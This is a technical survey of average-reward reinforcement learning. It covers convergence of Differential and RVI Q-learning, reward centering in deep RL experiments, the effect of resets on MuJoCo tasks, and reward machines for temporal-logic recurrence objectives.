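Values are not unique up to a constant when the tied cycles, or more generally the recurrent classes of optimal policies, are separate and no optimal policy can keep travelling between them. In Mahadevan's example, the two best cycles also tie, but they share state A, so their values are still unique up to a constant.

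The 2024 extension drops the uniqueness condition and covers all weakly communicating processes. The values then approach a bounded, connected set of solutions that has one fewer degree of freedom than the full set. In the Annex example, the gain estimate fixes the overall level of the values but not the difference between the depots' values. ĝ still converges to g*, and from some point on, choosing the highest-valued action in each state is an optimal policy.

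However, the estimates might never settle on one solution. They could stay near one for a long time, move on, and stay even longer near the next. *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration* warns that this can look like convergence in experimental data. It proves that the estimates settle on one solution under stricter conditions on the step sizes and the regularity of the updates, though that solution can differ from run to run.

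*On Convergence of Average-Reward Off-Policy Control Algorithms in Weakly Communicating MDPs* notes that weakly communicating MDPs are the most general class in which an algorithm can be guaranteed to find an optimal policy from a single stream of experience, so there is little room to extend the theory to a wider class.

### The access-control experiment

Wan, Naik and Sutton compared the two algorithms on the queueing task with ten servers and customers who pay 1, 2, 4 or 8. The task has 44 states and two actions, accept and reject, giving 88 state-action pairs. They ran each algorithm 30 times at each setting, for 80,000 steps per run. Both algorithms took a random action 10% of the time throughout.

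In a typical run of either algorithm, the reward rate started at about 2.2, which is what an agent earns by accepting every customer, and levelled off at about 2.6. Agents learned to accept everyone within a few steps, because accepting always gives a positive reward and all the values started at zero. The best possible rate is close to 2.7, but the agents kept taking some random actions, which lowered their reward.

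The algorithms differed mainly in how much tuning they needed. Differential Q-learning learned at about the same rate over a wide range of settings, and the best α did not depend on η. The researchers tried all 88 reference pairs for RVI Q-learning, which also did well with the best pair, but its results varied greatly from pair to pair. Good reference pairs included accepting a customer of priority 4 or 8 when two servers were free, which happens often under the best policy. Pairs with all ten servers free worked poorly because all ten are rarely free at once.

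The researchers conjectured that a good reference pair is one that occurs often under an optimal policy. If so, choosing one in advance requires knowing much of the solution. Using the mean of all the values as the reference avoids this choice, and it gave moderate results. This method is equivalent to Differential Q-learning with η = 1/88, so the gain estimate moves by only 1/88 of each value change. Differential Q-learning lets the designer choose a larger η.

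Using the maximum action value as the reference also avoids having to choose a state-action pair, but the agent may rarely visit the pair with the highest value. In one test, the agent had a 2% chance on each step of entering a state that gave a reward of 100 when the agent left it. RVI Q-learning with the maximum as its reference function did well in this test only for a narrow range of step sizes.

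These tasks are small enough to store every action value in a table, and on the queueing task, RVI Q-learning with a well-chosen reference pair did as well as Differential Q-learning. The experiments therefore support the claim that Differential Q-learning is easier to use, but not that it finds better policies.

### Removing the offset

The learned values differ from the centred bias by a constant, which an agent that needs the centred bias can also estimate. This constant is the average of the learned values over the states that the policy keeps visiting, and it is 4 for the delivery robot's values above. The gain is the same kind of average, taken over rewards, so a second copy of the algorithm can learn the constant by using the learned values in place of rewards.

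The guarantee for the control version requires a unique optimal policy. If several policies are optimal, small changes in the estimates can make the agent keep switching between them, and their biases may differ. The paper suggests always taking the first action whose value is within a small margin of the highest.

### How fast do the estimates converge?

A proof of convergence in the limit doesn't show how much experience the agent needs. Chen and Nanda (2025), in *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence*, gave the first finite-time analysis of average-reward Q-learning's latest estimates when the agent doesn't update the whole table at once. Under suitable assumptions, and ignoring any constant added to all the values, the mean squared error after k updates is proportional to 1/k, so halving the typical error takes four times as many updates. The step sizes adapt to the agent's past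 experience to compensate for updating some state-action pairs more often than others. With an added centring step, the values converge to the centred solution at the same rate.

Proofs of such rates usually need a contraction, either in each update or over several consecutive updates. *Achieving ε⁻² Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work either assumed a contraction, which is hard to check, or obtained much slower rates. In two 2024 results that did not make this assumption, the number of samples needed for an error of ε grew as 1/ε⁶ and 1/ε⁹, so halving the error would take 64 or 512 times as much data.

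Chen and colleagues recovered the 1/ε² rate by assuming only that some state is reachable from every other state under every deterministic policy. Home is such a state in the original delivery example, but the assumption would fail if the robot could wait at the printer forever.

Their method modifies the process so that at each step the agent stays where it is with probability 1/2. This breaks up fixed cycles like the one that made the printer robot's estimates alternate forever, without changing the best gain or the optimal actions. They then measure the error in a way that accounts for several steps ahead, and every update of the modified process is a contraction in this measure. The guaranteed reduction can be tiny. For the delivery robot, which takes up to five steps to return Home, it is about 0.1% per update.

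In *O(1/n) Convergence Rate for RVI Q-Learning*, Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026) proved a convergence rate for every weakly communicating process without requiring a contraction. They showed that the mean squared residual falls in proportion to 1/n after n rounds of updates, where the residual measures how far a table of values is from satisfying the Bellman equation. In these processes, the distance from the table to the nearest solution is at most a fixed multiple of the residual, so a small residual means that the values are nearly correct.

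The same rate holds for the expected loss in gain from following the learned policy. A finite process has finitely many deterministic policies, so each one is either optimal or worse than optimal by at least some minimum amount. In the delivery example this minimum is 1, the difference between the two runs. Once the residual is below this minimum, the policy must be optimal. The number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best gain, on average, therefore grows only as 1/ε.

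This rate appears better than the 1/ε² of Zurek and Chen's method, which is the best possible in the worst case. Both results can hold because the constant in the new bound depends on the process and can be enormous. It includes the sixth power of a quantity that is 256 for the delivery example with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and 256⁶ is about 3 × 10¹⁴. The analysis also assumes that every round updates the whole table, which a robot moving through a building can't do. The bound describes how the error eventually shrinks, so it can't be used to estimate how long a robot would need to train.

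### Actions of different lengths

An agent can learn faster if it chooses among options, which are whole courses of action such as "make a mailroom run", instead of single steps. Each option has its own rule for acting and a condition for stopping. When options or actions vary in length, the model is a semi-Markov decision process, and the gain is the reward per unit of time.

*Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2021) extends Differential Q-learning to options. The simplest version subtracts ĝ times the option's length, as SMART does, but this also multiplies any error in ĝ by that length. If ĝ is too low by 1, the TD error is too high by 5 for a five-step run and by 100 for a hundred-step run. Small step sizes would keep such updates stable but slow down learning about short options.

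The researchers' solution was to learn the expected length L of each option from each state and divide the updates by it:

δ = R − Lĝ + maxₒ′ Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + αδ/L

ĝ ← ĝ + ηαδ/L

Here R is the total reward collected during option o, and s′ is the state where it ends. L must be the option's expected length. Suppose the robot's only option always yields a reward of 15 and brings it back to Home, but takes two steps half the time and eight steps otherwise. The option takes five steps on average, so the gain is 15/5 = 3. If L were the actual length of each run, the updates would balance at the average of 15/2 and 15/8, or about 4.7, which is too high because it averages the two rates without accounting for the time spent at each.

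Wan and colleagues tested the algorithm in a grid of four rooms, where an agent repeatedly travelled from a start cell to a goal 16 steps away and received a reward of 1 per arrival. The agent learned most slowly with single steps alone. Options that led to the hallways between rooms sped up learning, but they weren't enough on their own because the goal was not in a hallway. The agent did best with both single steps and options. The paper also gives intra-option versions, which update after every step and can use that step to improve the estimates for every option that might have taken the same action.

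The later semi-Markov paper extends the convergence guarantee to all weakly communicating processes, including those where durations aren't whole numbers of steps. It also allows more kinds of reference function. For example, if a designer knows the best gain lies between 2 and 4, the algorithm can make stronger corrections whenever its estimate leaves that range.

*Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (Saha, Deb and colleagues, 2026) proved the first finite-time convergence rates for options. Apart from logarithmic factors, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/k after k rounds, whether the algorithm updates when an option ends or after every step. The algorithms look several decisions ahead and update the whole table in each round. The analysis also requires every policy to have a single recurrent class and every state to have some chance of leading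 directly back to itself. A delivery robot that chooses only between whole runs meets these requirements, because both runs start and end at Home. The result for updates after every step doesn't cover the same robot, because each step takes it somewhere else.

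## How well do these methods work with neural networks?

The convergence proofs for Differential Q-learning and RVI Q-learning assume a table with a separate entry for every state and action. A walking robot's joint angles and speeds have too many possible combinations for a table, so researchers use a neural network to estimate values, and often a second network to choose actions. The proofs don't cover neural networks, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Most of these experiments use discounted algorithms, sometimes with the average reward subtracted from each reward. Fewer use algorithms without discounting.

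### Why subtracting the average helps a network

Every discounted value includes the constant g/(1 − γ), which doesn't affect which action is best. With γ = 0.99, starting a mailroom run from Home has a value of 294.0, and making one printer run before switching to mailroom runs has a value of 292.1. The robot's choice depends on the difference of 1.9, so an error of 1% in either estimate can reverse it. If the robot subtracts the gain of 3 from every reward, both values fall by 300, to −6.0 and −7.9, and an error of 1% in either estimate can no longer reverse the choice.

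Naik and colleagues proposed this technique, reward centering, as an addition to almost any discounted algorithm for continuing tasks. It also helps when every reward shifts by the same constant. Adding 100 to every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies by gain, but with γ = 0.99 it adds 10,000 to every discounted value. The average reward also rises by 100, so the centred rewards stay the same.

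Naik and colleagues argue that the adjustable constant a network usually adds to its output doesn't replace centering as a way to account for the offset. The network learns this constant together with all its other weights, so the constant settles at a value that depends on them, and learning doesn't speed up as it does with centering.

Centering rewards can erase the objective of an episodic task. Suppose an agent in a maze receives −1 on every step until it finds the exit. The average reward is −1, so centering makes every reward 0, and the return is the same however long the agent takes.

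### Two ways to estimate the average

The simple method keeps a running average of the observed rewards:

ĝ ← ĝ + β(r − ĝ)

where β is a step size. As in undiscounted learning, this average is wrong if the agent follows a different policy from the one it is learning about. An error of k in the estimate leaves an offset of k/(1 − γ) in every value.

Naik and colleagues tested the simple estimate of average reward on a row of seven states. Exiting at the right end earns 7, exiting at the left end earns 1, and either exit returns the agent to the middle. A policy that goes left or right with equal probability earns an average of 0.25 per step. When the agent evaluated this policy while following one that goes right 70% of the time, the estimate settled near 0.5. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.25 shifts the estimated values by 25.

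The other method updates ĝ from the TD error, as Differential Q-learning does, with η again setting how fast ĝ moves relative to the values. The only change is that the error keeps the discount factor:

δ = r − ĝ + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

In the seven-state task, this estimate came much closer to 0.25, but it doesn't generally converge to the exact gain when γ is below 1. If a policy visits all n state-action pairs equally often, the estimate converges to the gain multiplied by ηn/(1 − γ + ηn). With 88 pairs, η = 1/16 and γ = 0.99, it converges to 99.8% of the gain, which reduces the offset from 100g to about 0.2g.

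A table-based discounted learner can still converge when ĝ, its estimate of the average reward, is poor. Ordinary Q-learning is the special case where ĝ stays at 0. Centering mainly affects the speed of learning.

### Results on small tasks

Naik and colleagues ran Q-learning on the queueing task with ten servers, with 50 runs of 80,000 steps at each setting. They recorded the highest action value in each state the agent visited near the end of training. The best agents earn about 2.6 per step on this task, so uncentred values should contain a constant of about 2.6/(1 − γ). The table compares this constant with the typical size of the learned values.

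| γ | 2.6/(1 − γ) | Learned values, uncentred | Learned values, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 13.0 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 26 | 26.6 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 260 | 268 | 0.42 |
| 0.999 | 2,600 | 1,434 | 0.51 |

Most of the uncentered values are close to the constant, but those in the last row had risen little more than halfway to it after 80,000 steps. The agent earned less reward at high discount factors without centering, whereas its performance with centering kept improving up to γ = 1 over a wide range of η.

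The researchers then added −8, −4, 4 or 8 to every reward. Uncentred Q-learning behaved very differently on each version of the task, while centred Q-learning learned at about the same rate on all of them.

Two of the other tasks used a neural network with DQN, a version of Q-learning that stores past transitions and learns from random batches of them. In one, the agent swings a pendulum upright and holds it there. DQN performed worse when γ was above 0.9 unless it used centering. In the other, the agent moves a crate to catch falling fruit, and centering again made the results insensitive to shifts in the rewards. These results suggested that a learner with centering could use a discount factor arbitrarily close to 1.

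### A larger set of continuing tasks

Wan and colleagues tested this on harder problems in 2025. They built 15 tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator that researchers use for robot control, and six from Atari video games. The MuJoCo tasks fall into three groups of five:

- The simulator never resets the robot.
- The simulator resets the robot when it falls or flips over, and the agent pays a penalty.
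- The agent decides when to reset.

The researchers compared four algorithms on the robot tasks. DDPG, TD3 and SAC learn from stored experience, and SAC also rewards the policy for staying somewhat random. PPO learns only from recent experience with its current policy and limits how much each update can change that policy. The researchers compared DQN, SAC and PPO on the Atari games. All five algorithms discount future rewards, but they were scored by average reward per step.

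Without resets, every algorithm learned to push an object to a target in most runs. For swimming, standing up from the floor, and the four-legged Ant with a wider range of leg movement, no algorithm learned a reasonable policy in most runs. To test whether the lack of resets caused these failures, the researchers made versions of the tasks in which the robot returned to a starting position with probability 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001 at each step. The next table shows the percentage improvement for the best of these three probabilities.

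| Task | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 370 | 465 | 1,384 | 9 |
| HumanoidStandup | 35 | 47 | 201 | 13 |
| Ant, wider leg movement | 37 | 46 | 150 | 34 |
| Reacher | – | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Pusher | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The percentages measure how much the agent's lead over a random policy grew:

(reward rate with resets − random policy's rate) / (reward rate without resets − random policy's rate) − 1

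An improvement of 100% means the lead over the random policy doubled. The percentages can be very large when an agent without resets barely beats the random policy, so the 1,384% for SAC reflects how badly it swam before as much as how well it swam afterwards. DDPG has no entry for Reacher because it did worse than the random policy there without resets.

### Two reasons why resets help

In HumanoidStandup, DDPG's robot stayed near one low position for long periods. The robot could have moved away, but DDPG explored too little to learn how. A random reset moves the robot out of such a position without the agent having to learn how to leave it.

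In Swimmer, the problem was that a recorded angle could grow without limit. Without resets, it drifted from 0 to −50 radians, about eight full turns, within the first million steps, whereas resets kept it near its starting value. With wrapped angles and no resets, the lead over a random policy grew by 1,608% for DDPG, 347% for TD3 and 1,027% for SAC. This is encouraging for designers, because a real robot can wrap an angle far more easily than it can return to its starting position.

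*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* examines more closely why agents get stuck. The agent had to move a two-jointed arm to a target. Reaching it earned a reward of 100 and made a new target appear. SAC learned the task when the arm was reset every 50 steps. Without resets, most of the ten runs failed or learned much more slowly, and the arm often stood still or pressed against a joint limit.

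The researchers removed SAC's reward for randomness and replaced its value network with a random one. The arm kept reaching targets if they replaced the network again at every step, but soon stopped if they kept the same random network throughout. They concluded that a settled value network can make the agent stick to a few actions for too long by giving those actions much higher values than others.

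Two remedies restored the lost performance in simulation: layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the value network, and making the policy more random whenever the average reward had stopped improving. On a real robot arm, with only one run of each experiment, normalisation repeatedly triggered emergency stops, while the added randomness worked. SAC learned without resets or either remedy on five other tasks with rare rewards, so the problem isn't universal.

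### When falling over pays

A robot that falls, returns to its starting position and sets off again has completed a cycle, which has a mean reward like any other. The same study found that this can be the best cycle. In the usual Hopper task, a one-legged robot receives a reward of 1 for each time step it stays up, plus its forward speed. When the researchers made the task continuing, the robot learned to dive forward, fall and dive again, because diving is faster than hopping.

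In the episodic version, a fall ends the episode and the robot loses all the reward it could still have earned, but in the continuing version it is upright again one step later. When the researchers removed the constant reward of 1 and subtracted 500 from the reward for each fall, SAC learned to hop as well as it did in the episodic task.

Wan and colleagues subtracted only 10 from the reward for each fall and found a milder version of the same behaviour. On Humanoid, in which a two-legged robot runs forward, SAC trained on the continuing task earned a reward of 8.01 per step and fell about 164 times in 10,000 steps, while SAC trained on the episodic task earned 6.16 and fell about once. The penalty for the extra falls was only 0.16 per step, so risky running still earned more reward overall.

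Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 had mixed effects. On Humanoid, SAC's falls dropped from 215 to 2, while its reward per step, excluding penalties, hardly changed (7.64 and 7.61). TD3's reward rose from 6.21 to 7.78, but on Ant, DDPG's reward dropped from 7.13 to 4.60. The penalty affects how well the agent learns as well as which behaviour is best, so designers may have to tune it like any other setting.

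Letting the agent choose when to reset should in theory work at least as well as the fixed rule, since the agent could copy that rule. PPO did better this way on two tasks, but all four algorithms did considerably worse on Humanoid. DDPG reset the robot about 3,120 times in 10,000 steps and earned 4.1 per step, less than the 4.6 that a random policy earns under the fixed rule.

### Centering on the larger tasks

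Wan and colleagues then added centering with the TD-based estimate. On the 15 robot tasks, the lead over a random policy grew by an average of 51% for DDPG, 22% for TD3, 158% for SAC and 9% for PPO. The figure for SAC comes almost entirely from Swimmer, where the gain was 2,273%. Without Swimmer, the averages are 28%, 17%, 7% and 7%, in the same order, and Humanoid accounts for much of the remaining gain. On the Atari games, the average gains were 11% for DQN, 22% for SAC and 19% for PPO. PPO's results on individual games ranged from a loss of 14% to a gain of 78%.

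The simple running average worked better with algorithms that learn from old experience than the theory suggests. Its average gains, again excluding Swimmer, were 20%, 16%, 3% and 5% for the four algorithms in the same order. A third method, which subtracts the mean value of a fixed set of state-action pairs, matched the TD-based estimate for DDPG but barely improved SAC. The TD-based estimate is the safest choice of the three, though its advantage on most tasks is small.

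Centering made the largest difference when the discount factor was high or the rewards were shifted. The next table covers Humanoid with resets after falls. It shows the percentage change in each algorithm's lead over a random policy, relative to the same algorithm's lead with γ = 0.99 and unshifted rewards.

| Change | Centering | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ raised to 0.999 | No | −75 | −53 | −68 | −42 |
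| γ raised to 0.999 | Yes | −3 | −13 | −9 | −7 |
| γ raised to 1 | Yes | −3 | −1 | −10 | −9 |
| 100 added to every reward | No | −106 | −132 | −114 | −46 |
| 100 added to every reward | Yes | −3 | −8 | −3 | −2 |

A change below −100 means that the agent did worse than random. Centering prevented almost all of this damage.

Even with centering, high discount factors hurt performance on some tasks. At γ = 1, SAC lost 54% on HumanoidStandup and 48% on the modified Ant, both without resets, and DDPG lost 61% on Humanoid when it controlled its own resets. Wan and colleagues note that none of the algorithms had solved the two tasks without resets even at γ = 0.99, and suggest that looking further ahead made them harder still. The 2024 finding that γ can approach 1 without loss therefore holds for the small tasks where Naik and colleagues tested it, and roughly for many larger tasks with resets,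 but designers still need to tune γ on the hardest tasks.

### Deep algorithms without a discount factor

Several algorithms optimise the gain directly. Each adapts an existing discounted algorithm.

| Algorithm | Adapted from | Main replacement |
|---|---|---|
| ATRPO (2021) | TRPO | The value network estimates the bias, and the average reward of each batch is the gain estimate |
| ARO-DDPG (2023) | DDPG | The value network learns by a form of Differential Q-learning |
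| RVI-SAC (2024) | SAC | The value network learns by a form of RVI Q-learning |

TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, changes its policy in small steps because its training data come from the old policy. Its theory guarantees that a small enough step won't make the discounted value worse. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (Zhang and Ross, 2021) showed that this guarantee becomes meaningless as γ approaches 1, because the lower bound on the change in reward per step falls to minus infinity.

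"On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion" derives a new bound that depends on Kemeny's constant, the expected number of steps to reach a state drawn at random from the policy's stationary distribution. When this constant is small, a small change in the policy has little effect on which states the agent visits, so larger updates are safe. The proof assumes that no policy visits states on a fixed period, so it doesn't cover the delivery robot.

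Zhang and Ross compared ATRPO with TRPO on three MuJoCo robots, training each for 10 million steps. During training, a robot that fell received a penalty of 100 and continued from a new starting position. On HalfCheetah, the easiest task, TRPO with its best discount factor did as well as ATRPO. On Humanoid, ATRPO scored 50.1% higher in tests of up to 1,000 steps and 913% higher in tests of up to 10,000 steps.

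The second figure mostly reflects how long the robots stayed on their feet, because each test ended at the first fall. In ten long tests, the ATRPO robot never fell. The TRPO robot ran slightly faster at first, but it fell within about 450 steps in half the tests and never lasted beyond 4,806. Staying upright is an advantage for a machine that has to run indefinitely, but it doesn't mean that ATRPO earned ten times as much per step. Raising γ didn't close the gap. TRPO's best γ on Humanoid was 0.95, lower than its best on the other two robots.

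ATRPO needs fresh experience for every update, which is hard to collect on a real robot. In *RVI-SAC*, Hisaki and Ono (2024) describe ARO-DDPG as the only earlier deep average-reward algorithm for continuous actions that learns from stored experience. ARO-DDPG learns a deterministic policy, but Hisaki and Ono wanted to keep SAC's random policy, which usually helps an agent learn from less data.

RVI Q-learning needs a reference function f(Q), but a neural network has no table of values to sum over. Hisaki and Ono take the highest action value in each of a random batch of stored states and average them. This average varies from batch to batch, and the variation feeds back into the learned values, so they subtract a smoothed average instead. They keep SAC's rule for improving the policy and prove that, with exact values, it never lowers the average reward, including SAC's reward for randomness.

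Hisaki and Ono also automated the choice of penalty for falling. The designer sets a limit on how often the robot may reset, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty to meet it. The limit is easier to choose than a penalty because it doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. On MuJoCo tasks, they report performance competitive with SAC at various discount factors and with ARO-DDPG. This is a more modest result than the one for ATRPO.

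*Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) also adapts SAC to the average-reward setting. In *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Rojas and Lee (2025) developed algorithms that learn the long-run distribution of rewards as well as its mean. A mailroom robot that gets 0 on four steps out of five and 15 on the other has the same gain as one that gets 3 on every step, but its owner might prefer the steadier rewards. Rojas and Lee report that their algorithms perform about as well as the versions that learn only averages.

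### Is it the averaging or the centering that helps?

ATRPO removes TRPO's discount factor and subtracts the average reward, which is called centering. Zhang and Ross compared it with ordinary TRPO. In the later study, centering alone substantially improved discounted algorithms on Humanoid, so it may account for part of ATRPO's advantage. Comparing ATRPO with a centered version of TRPO would separate the effect of centering from that of removing the discount factor.

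Wan and colleagues' results at γ = 1 come closest to such a test. Without discounting, the TD-based update has the same form as the one in Differential Q-learning, so these agents were effectively average-reward learners. They usually did about as well as the same algorithms with centering and γ = 0.99 on tasks with resets after falls, but often did worse on the tasks without resets. For these networks, most of the benefit came from subtracting the average reward, and removing the discount added little.

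Wan and colleagues did not test ATRPO, ARO-DDPG or RVI-SAC, and leave open whether such algorithms have the same difficulties. Some probably carry over. A robot that lies on the floor because it never tries the right movements will stay there whether or not its algorithm discounts rewards, and an angle that grows without limit will reach values the network was not trained on under either kind of algorithm. The reward offset should matter much less, since average-reward algorithms already subtract an estimate of the gain.

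## How can a reward say that something must keep happening?

Average-reward algorithms maximise how much reward an agent earns per step, but some requirements in continuing tasks aren't about rates. A delivery robot has to keep returning to its charger for as long as it runs, yet it gains nothing by charging as often as possible. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) distinguishes average reward, which is the rate at which reward accumulates, from a recurrence objective, which is the probability that the agent visits some set of states infinitely often.

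Suppose the robot in the delivery example can also make a charger trip from Home, which takes two steps and earns no delivery reward.

| Behaviour | Charger visits per step | Delivery reward per step | Keeps returning to the charger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charger trips only | 1/2 | 0 | Yes |
| One charger trip after every mailroom run | 1/7 | 2.14 | Yes |
| Charger trips after 1 mailroom run, then 2 more, then 3 more, … | 0 | 3 | Yes |
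| Mailroom runs only | 0 | 3 | No |

A reward of 1 per charger visit and 0 per delivery would make the first behaviour the best. The robot in the third row never stops returning to the charger, but its visits become so rare that their long-run frequency is 0. After 100 charger trips, it has taken 25,450 steps and averaged a reward of 2.98 per step. In the limit, it makes every move as often as the robot in the last row does, so every reward function gives the two robots the same gain.

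This can happen only because the third robot keeps changing its behaviour. Under a stationary policy in a finite process, a state the agent visits infinitely often has a positive long-run frequency.

### A formula and the automaton that checks it

Linear temporal logic, which dates from 1977, is a language for stating requirements on endless sequences of events. Two of its operators are F, for "eventually", and G, for "always". The formula F charger requires at least one visit to the charger, and G charger requires the robot never to leave it. Combining them gives

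G F charger

or "always eventually visit the charger". At every step, however late, there must still be a visit to come. In the opposite order, F G charger requires the robot to reach the charger at some point and stay there forever.

A Büchi automaton checks such a formula. *PlatoLTL* (2026) describes it as a finite-state machine that monitors progress towards satisfying the requirement. The automaton for G F charger needs two states, "waiting" and "charged". At each step it moves to "charged" if the robot is at the charger and to "waiting" if not. "Charged" is an accepting state, and the automaton accepts an endless sequence if it enters an accepting state infinitely often. It therefore accepts the first three behaviours in the table and rejects the fourth. A standard procedure builds an automaton for any formula in the logic. The requirements that Büchi automata can check are called ω-regular,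 and they include some that the logic can't express.

The automaton's state can also serve as the agent's memory. Suppose the robot must visit both the printer and the mailroom infinitely often. If it always chooses the same run at Home, it neglects one of them. It can alternate only if it remembers which run it made last. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) notes that researchers therefore commonly let the policy depend on both the environment's state and the automaton's. The agent then acts in a combined process, in which each state pairs an environment state with an automaton state.

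### Two requirements that defeat ordinary rewards

Once a designer has a formula, they need rewards whose best policies satisfy it with the highest possible probability. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that an ordinary reward function, which depends only on the current state, action and next state, can't always provide such rewards.

The proof uses a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The car has two states, the road and the station. On the road it can keep driving or turn in to the station, from which it returns to the road. Let x be the reward for a step of driving. A car that visits the station once and then drives forever has a gain of x, because a single visit doesn't change the long-run average. A car that never visits the station also has a gain of x. If the first car's policy is optimal, so is the second's, although the second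 car fails the task. Knowing all the transition probabilities doesn't help, because nothing here is random.

The paper's appendix gives a second counterexample that, unlike "exactly once", is a recurrence requirement. In a version with numbers, a robot in a hallway has to keep charging forever. It can take a lift, which delivers it with probability 0.9 to a room where it charges on every step, and otherwise traps it. Or it can wait for a shared charger, which is free with probability 1/100 at each step, and return to the hallway after charging. Waiting satisfies the requirement with probability 1, and taking the lift satisfies it with probability 0.9. However, with a reward of 1 per charge, the lift has an expected gain of 0.9 and waiting has a gain of 1/101.

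A designer who knew these probabilities could fix the problem by giving a reward of 200 for each use of the shared charger. But a learning agent's designer usually doesn't know them, so the rewards have to work for any probabilities. If the lift never failed and the shared charger were never free, only the lift would satisfy the requirement, so a step in the charging room would need a higher reward than a step of waiting. Suppose instead that the lift fails very rarely and the shared charger is free very rarely. The lift still has the higher gain, but waiting is now the only choice certain to succeed.

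Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that discounted rewards can fail even for the simple requirement of eventually reaching a goal. A route that is certain to reach the goal may take so long that its discounted value is lower than that of a quicker, riskier route.

### Rewards with a memory

A reward machine removes the obstacle by letting the reward depend on an internal state, which the machine updates after every transition. In the car example, it counts visits to the station as none, one or more than one. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the count is one and 0 otherwise. A car that visits exactly once therefore has a gain of 1. A car that never visits has a gain of 0, and so does a car that visits more than once, because its reward stays at 0 after the second visit.

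*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* extends this idea to every ω-regular requirement. Its machine tracks the state of an automaton and searches for parts of the combined process where the agent can satisfy the requirement forever by following one fixed action in each state. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent follows those actions. If the agent deviates, the reward stops and can resume only after the agent discovers a new transition.

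Under this scheme, almost every endless run has an average reward of either 1 or 0, so a policy's gain is the probability that it keeps earning rewards forever. In the hallway, the robot that waits earns 1 per step once it has discovered the shared charger, however seldom it charges. Waiting has a gain of 1 and taking the lift has a gain of 0.9, so waiting now correctly ranks higher.

The reward machine has to take the actual states and actions as input. Alur and colleagues had shown that no reward machine that reads only labels, such as "at the charger", works for "always eventually" in every environment. Such a machine must give more reward for constant charging than for never charging. Because it has finitely many states, its rewards during a long enough gap between charges come close to those for never charging. It therefore undervalues rare but certain visits, just as the ordinary reward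 did.

The general construction has two drawbacks. First, the machine records every transition the agent has encountered, so the number of its states can grow exponentially with the size of the process. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities, a machine about as large as the automaton is enough. Second, the combined process is usually not even weakly communicating, so the guarantees for Differential Q-learning don't apply. For instance, the car's count can never go from "more than one" back to "one".

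The paper instead solves a series of discounted problems, with γ = 1 − 1/k and a permitted error of 1/k in round k. The discounted solver fails in round k with probability at most 1/k². These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the failures eventually stop and the policy is optimal in every round from some point on. But the agent can't tell when it has reached that point. Without further knowledge of the process, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a number of steps fixed in advance.

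Wagner and colleagues work out what knowledge is needed when the learner can sample any action in any state. For average reward, the number of samples depends on the span of the bias and on B, a bound on the expected time a policy takes to reach its recurrent states. For recurrence the span drops out, but the learner needs about

1/p + B/ε²

samples per state-action pair, apart from logarithmic factors. Here ε is the permitted error in the probability of success, and p is a lower bound on the probabilities of transitions within the regions where the agent can stay forever. The term 1/p is unavoidable. Suppose the shared charger is either free one time in a thousand or permanently broken. Visits that rare hardly affect an average, but they decide whether waiting succeeds with probability 1 or 0. The learner needs on the order of a thousand samples to find out which.

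### Requirements that no finite stretch can violate

Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) take a narrower approach in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, one that works with ordinary average-reward algorithms. They consider only absolute liveness requirements. A requirement is of this kind if at least one sequence of behaviour satisfies it, and every sequence that satisfies it still does so after any finite stretch of behaviour is added to the front.

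G F charger is an absolute liveness requirement because, whatever the robot has done so far, it can satisfy the formula by starting to charge regularly now. No finite stretch of behaviour can violate such a requirement, since some continuation would always satisfy it, though the environment may not allow that continuation. "Visit the petrol station exactly once" and "never hit a wall" are not absolute liveness requirements, because a second visit or a single collision violates them permanently. A designer can turn any satisfiable formula into an absolute liveness requirement by putting F in front of it, but this weakens the requirement. For example, "eventually, never hit a wall again" permits any number of collisions first.

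This restriction suits an agent that learns from one unbroken stream of experience, because its early mistakes are only a finite stretch at the start. In a communicating process, the highest probability of satisfying an absolute liveness requirement is either 0 or 1, because an agent that can satisfy it from some state can first travel to that state. The hallway example's choice between frequent charging and certain charging can't arise in such a process, because no lift traps the robot forever.

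### Keeping the combined process communicating

A communicating environment doesn't guarantee a communicating combined process. Suppose a robot can move freely between a left and a right room and must eventually settle in either one. The automaton starts in a neutral state, and the agent chooses when to commit it to "left" or "right". This choice is permanent, even though the robot can still walk to the other room. An agent that commits early can never learn about the alternative.

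Kazemi and colleagues add a reset action that returns the automaton to its initial state without moving the robot. The reward is 1 for each accepting transition, a negative number c for each reset and 0 otherwise. The reset action makes the combined process communicating, because the robot can get from any pair of robot and automaton states to any other by returning to its starting position, resetting the automaton and following a path from there.

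Resets don't invalidate the result as long as the agent makes only finitely many. Everything before the last reset is a finite stretch, which can't make an absolute liveness requirement fail. The penalty has to be large enough to rule out resetting forever. Suppose every stationary policy that keeps resetting in the combined process does so on at least 1% of steps. With a penalty above 100, each such policy has a negative gain, while a policy that stops resetting has a gain of at least 0. The designer doesn't know this percentage in advance, so the penalty becomes another setting to tune.

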